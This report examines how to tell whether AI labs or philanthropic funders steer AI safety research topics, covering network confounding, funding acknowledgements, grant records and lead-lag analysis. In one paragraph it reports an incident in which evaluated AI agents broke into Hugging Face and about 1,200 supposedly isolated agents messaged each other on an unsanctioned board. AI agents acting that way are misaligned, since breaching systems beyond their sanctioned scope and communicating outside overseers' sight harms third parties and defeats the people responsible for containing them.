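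| All (200) | 70 | 31 (44%) | 130 | 29 (22%) |

In the bottom row, students who wrote with a lab were twice as likely to change topic. This difference arose because labs selected students or students selected labs, but an analyst who sees only that row may conclude that the labs steered them.

One-way drift in research topics does not establish influence. Students may drift towards the topics of senior lab co-authors, without the reverse happening, even if neither group influences the other. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler argued from a similar asymmetry in a well-known study of obesity among friends, using friendships that only one side had named. Shalizi and Thomas later simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people with no influence, and in about 77 per cent of them the apparent effect was still larger in the direction that Christakis and Fowler would expect. This can happen when the people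 at the two ends of a link differ systematically in a hidden trait whose relation to behaviour is nonlinear. Senior lab staff and doctoral students probably differ in this way.

In a second simulation in the same paper, Shalizi and Thomas put people of two types into a network where most links joined people of the same type, and gave everyone a choice at random. At each step, one person almost always copied a random neighbour's choice. One choice gradually became associated with one type, although type had no effect on anyone's preferences, and in one run the association later reversed. Labs and universities could similarly end up with different topics because people copy their colleagues, even if neither kind of employer has a reason to prefer one topic. Commercial motives may explain why companies concentrate on alignment and testing, but the difference in topic shares alone is not enough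 to show that they do.

A common shock can also make collaborators' topics converge, a problem that *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding.

### Estimating the hidden trait

Shalizi and Thomas suggested using the network itself as a stand-in for the hidden trait. If people link to others like themselves, those with the same trait should form clusters, and an analyst could compare people within a cluster. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, later proved that this works under certain conditions. Their method first estimates each person's position in the network and then fits

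Y_i(t+1) = α₀ + α₁ Y_i(t) + β Σ_j A_ij Y_j(t) + γ Ĉ_i + noise

Here Y_i(t) could be the share of author i's papers in year t that are about interpretability, A_ij indicates whether i and j are linked, and Ĉ_i is i's estimated position. The coefficient β measures influence. Without the position term, β would also include the effect of similar people forming links.

The proof assumes that the network stays fixed, that a person's position captures everything that affects who links to whom, and that each link forms independently once the positions are known. Co-authorship violates the last assumption because one paper with ten authors creates 45 links at once. A single large project can therefore look like a cluster of like-minded people. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (Um, 2024) extends the method to several networks and to nonlinear effects, and allows for uncertainty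 about the positions. It applies the method to secondary-school teachers who ask each other for advice, where links form one at a time. For AI safety, an analyst might do better to estimate positions from a network of individual contacts, such as replies on a forum, and use co-authorship only to measure exposure to labs.

A simpler check uses people who could not yet have had any influence. Shalizi and Thomas describe work by Felix Elwert and Christakis that adds a third person who is as similar to the subject as the real contact is, but who is assumed to have no effect. Any apparent influence from that person measures the bias. Future co-authors could fill this role in AI safety. If students' topics follow those of their current lab co-authors and those of lab researchers they first write with two years later equally closely, selection explains the pattern. The check fails if the student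 and the future co-author were talking before they wrote together, which is common.

### Researchers who change sector

Career moves help because an analyst can compare the same researcher before and after the move. The researcher's permanent tastes are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain a change in topic. Fixed-effects models of researchers whose support changes rely on the same idea.

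In a hypothetical example, 50 researchers move from universities to labs, and the share of their papers on interpretability rises from 10 per cent in the three years before the move to 30 per cent in the three years after. Over the same period, the share among similar colleagues who stay rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Half of the movers' 20-point increase would then be a trend that affected both groups, and the other 10 points could be the effect of the lab.

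The comparison removes only permanent differences. A professor who becomes fascinated by interpretability in March and joins Anthropic in September changed topic for her own reasons and took the job as a result. An analyst should check whether a researcher's papers were shifting towards the lab's topics before the move, although work begun in March may not be published by September. The affiliation on a paper can also mislead, since researchers often finish old projects after changing jobs and may list the new employer. A lab's publication rules can also change the mix of topics in a researcher's papers after the move, even if the research stays the same.

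Moves out of labs are informative for the same reason. If people who leave a lab soon return to their earlier topics, the lab was probably directing their work. If they keep the lab's topics, either the lab persuaded them or it hired people who already preferred those topics. Their papers from before they joined could help distinguish these two explanations.

When a professor leaves a university for a lab, the most useful comparison may involve her university co-authors. They chose to work with her before she had any connection with the lab, so they did not choose her for that connection. If they shift towards the lab's topics after she joins, and co-authors of similar professors who stayed do not, influence is a better explanation than it would be for new collaborations. It is still not certain, because old co-authors tend to share interests and may already have been moving in the same direction.

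Few authors are likely to have moved between a university and a lab. In Thieser's network, fewer than a tenth of the 1,815 authors had more than one affiliation, and only some of those had made such a move. Dividing them by lab, year and direction would leave few people in each group. They are also mostly established researchers whom a lab wanted to hire, so an effect found among them may not apply to the doctoral students who make up much of the field.

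## Funding acknowledgements and grant records

An author's affiliation shows a job at a lab but not a philanthropic grant. To find the funders, analysts search the acknowledgements and compare them with the grants that funders announce. Authors nearly always name their employer but may leave out a grant, so a dataset that combines affiliations with acknowledgements tends to overstate the labs' role in a field relative to the funders'.

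### From an acknowledgement to a grant

Suppose a paper contains this acknowledgement: "OpenPhil supported this work. We thank OpenAI for API credits and Jane Roe of Anthropic for comments." It mentions three organisations, but only OpenPhil gave money.

An analyst first has to find the funding acknowledgement in each paper. NeurIPS tells authors in its 2026 template not to acknowledge funders in the footnotes attached to their names. Authors at other venues may do so, which means a program has to search both the first page and the end of the paper.

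The program then extracts the funders' names, a step where results differ even among large databases. *Acknowledging the Difficulties*, a post on the bibliometrics blog Leiden Madtrics, compares how four databases recorded one acknowledgement of the US Department of Energy and the American Heart Association. Dimensions and Scopus recorded both funders, Web of Science recorded only the department, and Crossref recorded only the association. A safety paper with one government grant and one philanthropic grant could therefore appear purely publicly funded in one database and purely philanthropically funded in another.

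The next step is to merge the variants of each funder's name. "Open Philanthropy", "OpenPhil" and "Coefficient Giving" are one funder. Arb Research thank "OpenPhil Coefficient Giving" for funding their 2025 review, and a simple program would record that as a fourth name. The analyst must also decide which bodies to count as one organisation. The Dutch research council NWO has eight suborganisations and a further body that manages nine national institutes, according to Leiden Madtrics' *To Count or not to Count*. In AI, one such decision is whether a gift from Google counts as support from Google DeepMind.

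Telling funders apart from others who are thanked requires reading the sentence around each name. In the invented acknowledgement, OpenPhil gave money, OpenAI gave in-kind support, and an Anthropic employee gave advice. Support can also easily be defined too loosely. For the master's thesis *Big Tech and research funding*, Ahmadov (2022) collected 134,748 papers with some connection to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Facebook or Netflix. Only 20,268 acknowledged funding from one of these companies. The other 85 per cent came from conferences that the companies had sponsored, which Ahmadov calls indirect support. By that rule, a company that sponsors a large machine learning conference supports every paper there, including papers by people who have never dealt with the company.

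Finally, the analyst looks for the grant record. A typical one is *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025) from Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. It gives the recipient, the date (June 2025), the amount ($12,545) and the purpose, a workshop on technical AI governance. It lists no authors or papers, so the analyst would have to match them through the workshop's programme. It also states that the grant came from a request for proposals on AI governance, which an acknowledgement rarely mentions. This helps the analyst tell steering from selection, because it shows that the funder chose the subject before receiving applications.

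To check such matching, researchers need papers whose funding they already know. *Open funding metadata* compares two open databases using 5,004 publications from NWO grants. A similar test in AI safety would need a funder to publish a list of the papers it funded.

### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The LessWrong count of conference papers is part of the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset that also contains the most direct data on who supports safety papers. Its makers sorted the 55,794 accepted papers by subject, then searched the full text of the 2,328 safety papers. A program looked for listed safety organisations, fellowships and funders on each paper's front page and in its acknowledgements. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention.

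*How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that about 600 of the papers have a verified connection to an organisation or funder on the list. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8. Open Philanthropy therefore dominates the philanthropic support that authors report, but about 95 per cent of the safety papers do not credit it.

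The share of safety papers with a connection has fallen as the field has grown. It was 5 of 9 in 2019 and 150 of 954, or 16 per cent, in 2026. (The 2026 conferences accepted 999 safety papers, but the program could not retrieve 45 whose titles had changed.) The 2019 share is a poor baseline because one connected paper more or less would move it by 11 percentage points. The share for all years before 2026 is a better one. If about 600 papers in total have a connection, then about 450 of the 1,329 earlier papers do, or about a third.

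The search errors that the makers report are too small to explain the fall from a third to 16 per cent. They estimate that they missed around 10 per cent of affiliations with the listed organisations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 per cent. If the true share had stayed at a third, the search must have missed more than half of the connected papers in 2026, which could happen only if the list had gone badly out of date, for example by omitting many new organisations.

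The Tracker's makers conclude that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the established safety organisations. Labs and funders may still have kept their influence over the agenda, because a group can take up a lab's topic without any connection that the Tracker would record. But the numbers make it hard to argue that funders directly paid for most of the recent growth.

No edition with papers from NeurIPS 2026 had appeared by early October 2026, so the figures for that year cover only ICLR and ICML.

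### Who gets the credit for a fellowship paper

An attribution rule credits a paper with several affiliations to one organisation or splits the credit among them. The Tracker's main rule credits each paper to the organisation that seems to have led it. A company gets credit only if its own authors led the work, but a fellowship programme gets credit even if the authors mention it only in the acknowledgements.

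By this rule, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If every affiliation counts, Google DeepMind leads with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Google DeepMind's staff therefore contributed to at least 65 papers that the Tracker credits to other organisations. The Tracker's makers say they were deliberately lax about naming non-corporate organisations as leaders, which raised Mila's count but not the companies'.

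The table applies four rules to an invented paper. Three of its four authors are at a university, and one of those three is a MATS fellow. The fourth is a mentor at Google DeepMind. All four thank MATS and Open Philanthropy.

| Rule | Who gets the paper |
|---|---|
| Lead organisation, as in the Tracker | MATS: 1 |
| Any affiliation | University: 1; Google DeepMind: 1 |
| Fractional authorship | University: 0.75; Google DeepMind: 0.25 |
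| Acknowledged philanthropic funder | Open Philanthropy: 1 |

The choice of rule could determine whether a study finds labs or funders more prominent. None of the rules depends on who proposed the topic. MATS says it matches fellows to mentors by fit, and that fellows produce papers or other written results by the end of the programme. If the mentor supplied the research question, the hypothetical paper is evidence of a lab's influence, although the Tracker would credit a philanthropically funded programme. If the fellow arrived with the question, the lab and the funder may have had no influence on it. Some papers describe each author's contribution, which could help an analyst find out who conceived the project.

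A funder's total also depends on whether it includes papers from fellowships the funder has supported. Coefficient Giving has supported MATS, and adding the 48 MATS papers to the 120 that credit Open Philanthropy would give a total between 120 and 168, depending on how many MATS papers already thank the funder. The 48 papers equal only about a quarter of the roughly 185 to which MATS had contributed by Kidd's count, although his figure presumably includes some outside these three conferences.

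### Why acknowledgements undercount support

General operating grants are probably the largest gap in funding acknowledgements. When a funder pays for an organisation's rent, salaries and computers, its researchers may have no specific grant to acknowledge. Their papers name the organisation, and the funder appears only in its own grant records. An analyst could credit the funder with a share of each paper proportional to its share of the organisation's budget, but that assumes the money supported every project equally.

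Regranting hides the original donor. For example, the Tracker's post credits BlueDot but not BlueDot's funder, Coefficient Giving. A search of acknowledgements would therefore miss Coefficient Giving's connection to the Tracker, a dataset that counts Coefficient Giving's grants.

Authors may leave out in-kind support because they do not think of it as funding. A footnote in the forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* mentions that every MATS fellow receives "12k in compute", and that for some papers much of it went to building datasets. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) requires authors to declare third-party support, explicitly including computing hardware and cloud services. It does not mention early access to an unreleased model, which may matter more to a safety researcher than donated hardware.

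Lab salaries rarely appear in funding statements either. The NeurIPS rules separate funding for the submitted work from other financial interests, and authors don't have to list their primary affiliation as one of those interests. An analyst who counted only acknowledgements would conclude that Anthropic supports very little research. However, a professor who lists a university as her primary affiliation must declare a part-time lab job she held in the 36 months before submission. A fellowship that set her research interests five years earlier falls outside that period.

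Papers submitted for anonymous review often lack acknowledgements. ICML tells authors to leave acknowledgements and grant numbers out of submissions, and NeurIPS also forbids acknowledgements at that stage. Authors add them to the final version after acceptance. A program that downloads the submitted version will find no funders, and a dataset that mixes submitted and final versions will show differences in funding that only reflect which version was collected.

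Disclosure rules also differ, so comparing conferences or years is risky. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* asks for a "brief statement" of relevant conflicts and sources of financial support in the final paper. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* asks for funding and interests "that could create a conflict of interest". An author who sees no conflict in a charitable grant might omit it, although the detailed instructions include private foundations and charities.

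The *Funding sources disclosure* for the 2023 meeting of ACM FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, required authors to describe each funder's or employer's role in designing the study, obtaining and analysing the data, and approving the manuscript. These descriptions would be much better evidence that a funder steered the research than the funder's name alone. They would still miss cases where a researcher chose a topic because she expected a funder to like it, since the funder may have had no role once the study began.

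### What the databases lose

Databases also miss some of the acknowledgements that authors write. Most evidence of how often this happens comes from journal articles. In *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016) read the acknowledgements of 7,510 British cancer papers from 2011 and coded the funders by hand. Web of Science had funding data for about 93 per cent of the papers that acknowledged a funder, but it listed the funders incorrectly for about a third of papers, which is a more serious problem when comparing funders.

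A larger study, *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (2023), gives similar results. It covers 12.8 million publications in Web of Science, of which 60.6 per cent have funding data. The researchers checked samples of 150 papers without such data and found acknowledgements that the database had missed in 24 papers from 2009 and 8 from 2018. If the 2009 rate held for the whole collection, the database would miss about 9 per cent of papers with acknowledged funding. At the 2018 rate, it would miss about 3 per cent.

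*Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (2016) found that Web of Science had consistent funding data only for articles and reviews, and that its data from before 2009 were unreliable. Coverage of AI safety papers is probably worse because most of them appear at conferences. *Funding information in Web of Science* (Liu, Tang and Hu, 2020) still found that coverage varied by document type, language and year. It also found many records that name a funder or grant number but lack the acknowledgement text, so searching only that text would miss them.

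Scopus may miss more acknowledgement text than Web of Science. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) checked 14 papers with acknowledgements and found the text missing from Scopus for five and from Web of Science for two. The sample is tiny, but it is a reason to be cautious about the Scopus study of industry-funded AI papers, in which 39 per cent of papers had no recorded funding.

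These error rates apply only to written acknowledgements. Researchers need a source outside the paper to find support that authors didn't mention.

### Financial ties in CVs

Academic CVs can list awards, fellowships and past jobs that have no connection with any particular paper. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020; final version 2021) used CVs and personal websites to study technology companies' ties to professors. They checked whether each tenure-track computer science researcher at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received an award or grant from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They recorded the answer as yes, no or unknown. They counted researchers as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020.

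| Faculty | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, as a share of known cases | Possible range for all faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The last column shows what the share would be if none or all of the unknown cases had received company money. The true figure is probably below the share among known cases, because people without company money are more likely to end up as unknown. A single award on a personal page is enough for a yes, while a no requires something close to a full CV. Abdalla and Abdalla also treated published CVs as complete, which pushes the share down because any award that a professor left out counts as a no.

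Abdalla and Abdalla report that 58 per cent of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", and infer that the companies can influence what these people work on. Their data support a weaker claim, that 58 per cent of the faculty whose funding is known had received such money at some point in their careers. The figure for AI researchers in general is also 58 per cent. Companies may simply fund AI researchers, some of whom write about ethics, and Abdalla and Abdalla note this as a possible confounder.

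When past employment and support during graduate study are included, 84 per cent of all known cases had a tie, as did 32 of the 33 known cases in AI ethics. A measure that covers nearly everyone cannot explain why researchers choose different topics, because almost no one without a tie is left for comparison.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare the companies with the tobacco industry, which funded academic research for decades after studies linked smoking to cancer. By 1986, the industry's Council for Tobacco Research claimed to have spent more than $130 million on research that had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often decided what to fund, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. A search of acknowledgements would have found the council's grantees but not the scientists it turned away,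 even though those rejections were a large part of its influence on the research agenda.

The public learned of the council's motives from internal documents released in litigation. No such documents exist for the technology companies as a group, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies intended to influence academia. They also concede that many people think technology companies have been good for society on balance, and that harm is harder to trace to an algorithm than to a cigarette. They kept the analogy partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction" to conflicts of interest, because readers of early drafts had been defensive. When some of those readers argued that peer review would protect research from its funders, the brothers replied that medicine had peer review too and did not treat it as a solution.

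*The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021), a *New Statesman* interview with Mohamed Abdalla, reports that some researchers welcomed the published paper's analogy, while academics at another conference dismissed the paper as "conspiratorial". Abdalla proposed a central body to manage companies' funding of elite universities, but did not expect it to happen. He had interned at Google, and the Vector Institute, one of his funders, gets about a third of its money from industry. Under the paper's coding rules, the internship alone would count as a financial tie to Big Tech.

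Abdalla and Abdalla's study has no category for philanthropic funders, but another researcher could add one and apply the method to AI safety. CVs would reveal fellowships and internships that safety papers omit. They usually include dates, so the researcher could see whether a change of topic came before or after the funding. Missing information was Abdalla and Abdalla's biggest obstacle, and it would still be an obstacle in a study of AI safety.

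### Estimating the number of missing papers

Capture-recapture offers a way to estimate how many funded papers no source records. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An analyst can treat two incomplete lists of papers as the two catches. If the first list has n₁ papers, the second has n₂, and m papers are on both, the estimated total is

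N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, a search of acknowledgements finds 100 papers that a funder supported. The funder's grantees report 80 papers, 40 of which the search also found. The estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. The two lists together contain 140 different papers, so about 60 are missing. With numbers this small, chance alone gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 165 to 230 for the total.

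The second list is realistic. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier collection of research on the safety of transformative AI, found papers by asking safety organisations what they had produced and by following references in review articles.

The formula assumes that a paper on one list is no more likely than any other paper to be on the other list. That is probably false in AI safety. Researchers at well-known safety organisations know the funder's staff and may need another grant, so they have reasons to thank the funder and to report their papers. A university student with a small grant may do neither. The next table splits the same invented papers into these two groups.

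| Papers by | Acknowledgement list | Grantees' list | On both | Estimated total | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety organisations | 70 | 50 | 35 | 100 | 15 |
| Others | 30 | 30 | 5 | 180 | 125 |
| Sum of the groups | 100 | 80 | 40 | 280 | 140 |
| Calculated without the split | 100 | 80 | 40 | 200 | 60 |

If the lists are independent within each group, the funder supported 280 papers and the simple estimate misses 80 of them. Most of the missing papers come from people outside the safety organisations. The two groups may work on different topics, so an analyst who ignored these papers would undercount the funder's output and could also misjudge which topics it supports.

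Dependence between the lists can also make them overlap less than chance predicts, which makes the estimate too high. For example, staff paid from a general operating grant may never thank the funder, although their employer reports all their papers, while individual academics may thank the funder in every paper and report nothing. Failed matches also raise the estimate. If 5 of the 40 shared papers were missed because their titles had changed, it would rise from 200 to 229.

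Splitting the papers into groups helps only if every funded paper has some chance of appearing on each list. A paper that relied on computing time from a regranted donation may have no chance of appearing on either list, and no formula can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many such papers exist. It would be more reliable to draw a random sample of safety papers, including some with no acknowledgement, and ask their authors who paid for the work, who supplied computing time or model access, and who suggested the topic.

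## The timing of grants, lab papers and shifts between topics

A funder or lab that steered researchers towards a topic must have acted before they wrote the papers it influenced. Grants and papers are dated, so analysts can look for an actor whose funding or output regularly shifts before other researchers' topics do. Economists have standard methods for this, but they work best with long time series and known delays, and AI safety has neither.

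### Lead-lag correlations, Granger tests and event studies

A lead-lag analysis tests whether changes in one series regularly come before changes in another. In the simplest version, the analyst correlates each year's interpretability papers with grants from the same year, from each of several earlier years and from later years. If the correlation is highest for grants made two years earlier, grants appear to lead papers by two years.

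Two series that both grow every year will correlate strongly at almost any time lag, whichever series comes first. An analyst should convert them to year-on-year changes or to shares of a total before comparing them. Otherwise, anything else that has grown since 2015 will seem to have driven the growth of safety research.

A distributed-lag model estimates the effects of several past years together:

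y_t = α + β₀x_t + β₁x_(t−1) + … + β_K x_(t−K) + γz_t + ε_t

Here y_t is a topic's share of papers in year t, and x_(t−k) is the grant money for that topic k years earlier. The term z_t covers measurable factors that affect everyone, such as the topic's popularity outside safety, and ε_t is the unexplained remainder. Each β_k is the estimated change in the share k years after an extra unit of grant money. If grants take two years to produce papers, β₀ and β₁ should be near zero and β₂ should be positive.

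The Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, adds the topic's own past to this model, because a topic that grew last year will probably grow this year too. The analyst checks whether past grants improve a forecast of papers made from past papers alone, then swaps the two series to check whether past papers help to predict grants. If one series improves the forecast of the other, economists say that it "Granger-causes" the other, but the test only measures prediction.

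Eleven full years of data, from 2015 to 2025, are very few for such a test. With two years of lags for each series, only nine years are usable, and the model has five coefficients. For a result to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, past grants would have to remove about 78 per cent of the squared forecasting error that remains after accounting for the topic's own history, so the test would miss most real effects. Testing 18 topics in both directions takes 36 tests, and about two should pass by chance. Monthly data would supply more points, but authors post many papers around the same few conference deadlines. Pooling the topics also helps, but it assumes that theory and experiments take equally long.

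In an event study, the analyst picks one dated event, forecasts a topic's share from the years before it, and compares the forecast with what happened. Suppose a topic's share was 10, 12 and 14 per cent in the three years before a lab released a tool. Continuing the trend would give 16 per cent for the next year, so if the share was 20 per cent, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. Similar topics that the tool did not affect give a better forecast than a straight line. If the share began to climb faster before the release, either people knew the tool was coming or something else drew them to the topic.

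### Why coming first is not enough

Grants can precede a boom in papers on a topic without causing it. Grantmakers who regularly talk to researchers hear about promising work long before anyone publishes it, and may fund a topic because they expect it to grow.

Researchers can also anticipate funders. Before launching its 2021 request for proposals (RFP) for alignment projects, Open Philanthropy asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, to comment on a draft, in *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP*. Anyone who read the draft could have started to change direction before the launch, and that change would look like an earlier trend in an event study dated to the launch.

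The delay between a grant and its papers is long and variable. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy hoped to decide on applications within about two months and expected each project to last six months to two years. If conference review takes about four months, the papers would appear one to two and a half years after the application. The 2021 call took longer to produce awards. Open Philanthropy published the call's interpretability section, by Olah, on 29 October 2021, and *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) dates the awards to April 2022.

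Labs' publication delays are even harder to estimate, because a lab can put a result on its website within days or hold it back for competitive reasons.

The invented series below shows how much these delays matter. It counts a funder's new interpretability grants, the papers that come from them two years later, and the labs' papers on the same topic.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
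| New grants | 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Lab papers | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Papers from grants | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Judged by publication dates alone, the labs appear to lead, because their papers peak in year 3 and the grantees' papers peak in year 4. If a grant is assumed to take one year to yield a paper, the funder's decisions peak in year 3, at the same time as the lab papers. With the true delay of two years, the decisions peak in year 2, a year before the lab papers. But if the labs also worked for two years on each paper, their project starts peaked in year 1, a year before the funder's decisions.

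Unequal delays can also make one group appear to lead others when all of them are responding to the same event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, all published reports on the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, August 2026).

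Suppose a university group read the news in July and switched to agent containment that week. Its conference paper would probably appear in 2027. If a funder reacted just as fast, its grantees' papers would appear in 2027 or 2028. A lead-lag analysis of the papers would then put OpenAI first, universities next and grantees last, although all three had responded to the same event at the same time. A grant made in autumn 2026 might even pass a Granger test, because it would come before a surge of papers that were already in progress.

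### A genealogy of money and papers

The most detailed public timeline combining AI safety funding and papers is a genealogy of the field posted on LessWrong in 2026. Its data are public, but it has not been peer reviewed. It records 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, involving 129 actors and 18 research directions, and includes 79 itemised grants worth $763.6 million in total. Its author also searched arXiv for papers in each direction, then ran a combined search that counts each safety paper only once.

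The first two rows below come from the genealogy. The third divides the second by the first, which the genealogy does not do.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, each counted once | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |
| Interpretability papers | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| Interpretability relative to all safety papers | 20% | 19% | 14% | 12% | 17% |

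The post's description of interpretability's growth as a steady exponential rise is fair for the number of papers, but interpretability's share of safety research fell until 2024 and had not fully recovered by 2025. The percentages are rough because the two counts come from different searches and some interpretability papers may be missing from the total. Interpretability's share of safety papers also fell in Silva's conference data.

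According to the genealogy, money and attention rarely align, and "one tends to follow the other by years". But it doesn't estimate a lag, and it contains no lead-lag correlation, Granger test or event study. It mainly compares each direction's total grants with its total papers, and a mismatch between those totals doesn't show which came first. The author says that the causal story is interpretation, and that event counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched.

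The genealogy's yearly figures show that the choice of lag could easily determine the result. Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and fell to about $28 million in 2024, while the number of safety papers rose sixfold. Compared year by year, grants seem to suppress research. Shifting the grants forward three years puts their peak in 2024, when the number of papers grew fastest. The fall in giving is also uncertain, because the genealogy's counting method changed for 2024 and Open Philanthropy's own figure for that year is about $50 million.

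The genealogy also dates money early and research late, which makes funding appear to lead the research. Open Philanthropy paid its $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, but the genealogy places all of it in 2017. Some of the government entries are announced budgets, such as Australia's A$29.9 million over four years, of which little may have been spent. The author warns that a term such as "scalable oversight" appears in arXiv searches later than the work it describes.

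AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, is the topic that comes closest to showing a measured lead of grants over papers. The genealogy shows grants from 2021 onwards and a rise in papers only later. But most of the early money went to Redwood Research, which received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, and according to the genealogy, Redwood had a formal control agenda only by 2023. The author seems to have labelled the earlier grants by what the recipient became known for. If so, they show that a funder backed an organisation that later chose this topic.

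Research on evaluations, by contrast, seems to run ahead of its funding. The genealogy lists no itemised funding for evaluations before 2024, then $96.7 million. Yet a 2023 overview of safety funding on the Effective Altruism Forum lists ARC Evals, the evaluation group that became METR, among the recipients of that year's first round of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn. The genealogy records only yearly totals for that fund, so its grants to evaluators do not appear under evaluations.

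The genealogy's largest gap is probably recent philanthropic funding. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a fellowship with the funder's technical safety team, puts the team's 2025 grants at more than $150 million. The genealogy lists $176.8 million from the same funder across all years. Six earlier grants to OpenAI, Redwood and two university centres account for $116 million of that, so at most $61 million can be from 2025. At least $89 million of the 2025 grants therefore appears to be missing. Some of that may never become public, and the total of unpublished AI safety grants is unknown, according to the forum post *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

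### Interpretability's 37-fold gap

In the genealogy, interpretability has 36.9 times as many papers as its grants would predict. The prediction is the topic's $1.04 million in grants multiplied by the average number of papers per grant dollar across the field.

The genealogy's figure of $1.04 million is much too low. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.64 million over four years to EleutherAI, an open-source research group, for interpretability alone, and $1 million to Harvard for work on interpretability, controllability and safety. Northeastern University was to receive one grant of $1,095,017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024), and another of $116,072, according to its *Northeastern University* (2023). Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* (2024) records a further $737,000.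 These five grants total $5.59 million, over five times the genealogy's figure.

Other grants have no topic label. Open Philanthropy reports that the 2021 call led to $15.7 million in awards. It lists the 23 recipients by research direction, with five under interpretability, but doesn't break down the total. If every recipient got the same amount, interpretability received about $3.4 million.

Labs' own spending is also missing. The 2023 overview on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated it at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying a guess at the number of safety staff at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture by the cost of employing them. For illustration, the last row of the table assumes that a fifth of this went to interpretability for five years. It also adds the labs' other safety spending to the field's total, which changes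 the average.

| Money counted for interpretability | Total | Papers relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in the genealogy | $1.04 million | 37 times |
| The five grants above | $5.6 million | about 7 times |
| Plus an equal share of the 2021 call | $9 million | about 4 times |
| Plus assumed lab spending | $41 million | about 1 |

Under these assumptions, the gap disappears. Counting a single investment that the genealogy lists would also close it. Investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, but the author keeps equity separate from grants because investors expect a return. That separation is sensible in a table of philanthropy, but it excludes nearly 50 times the sum used to claim that attention has outrun money.

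So the 37-fold gap mostly reflects which money the genealogy counts, and it doesn't show why interpretability grew. The field may have grown on lab salaries and private investment, which would fit the view that labs set the agenda. It may also have grown because university researchers can study small open models without an earmarked grant.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A natural experiment is an outside event that changes one actor's support for reasons unrelated to the research topics. It avoids the problem of anticipation because nobody chose its date with the research in mind.

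The best-known candidate is the end of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund opened in February 2022. By August it had granted $18.7 million to AI safety projects according to the genealogy's count of named grants, or about $32 million according to a broader estimate. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, for reasons unrelated to alignment research.

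OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In the genealogy's count, the number of safety papers rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023, so someone running a careless event study would conclude that losing a major funder doubled the field's output. Comparing FTX grantees with other safety researchers would remove some of ChatGPT's effect, but only if the release affected both groups equally. People who had just lost their income may have been more willing to switch to a newly popular topic or take a job at a lab.

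The fund's grants also had no common subject. They included $5 million for Ought to build the research tool Elicit, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell, and smaller sums for a student programme and a survey of AI forecasts. When such a funder disappears, no single topic's share of papers should fall, even if the grants had influenced every recipient.

Comparing researchers funded in July 2022 with those funded in September would make better use of the bankruptcy. The two groups had equal reason to count on their money, and both were working when ChatGPT came out. But the September group was far more likely to lose its grants, because recipients had to return many of those made after 11 August, three months before the filing. If the September group then left its topics more often than the July group, the grants had been keeping people on those topics. If both groups carried on as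 before, the fund had mostly selected people who would have done the work anyway.

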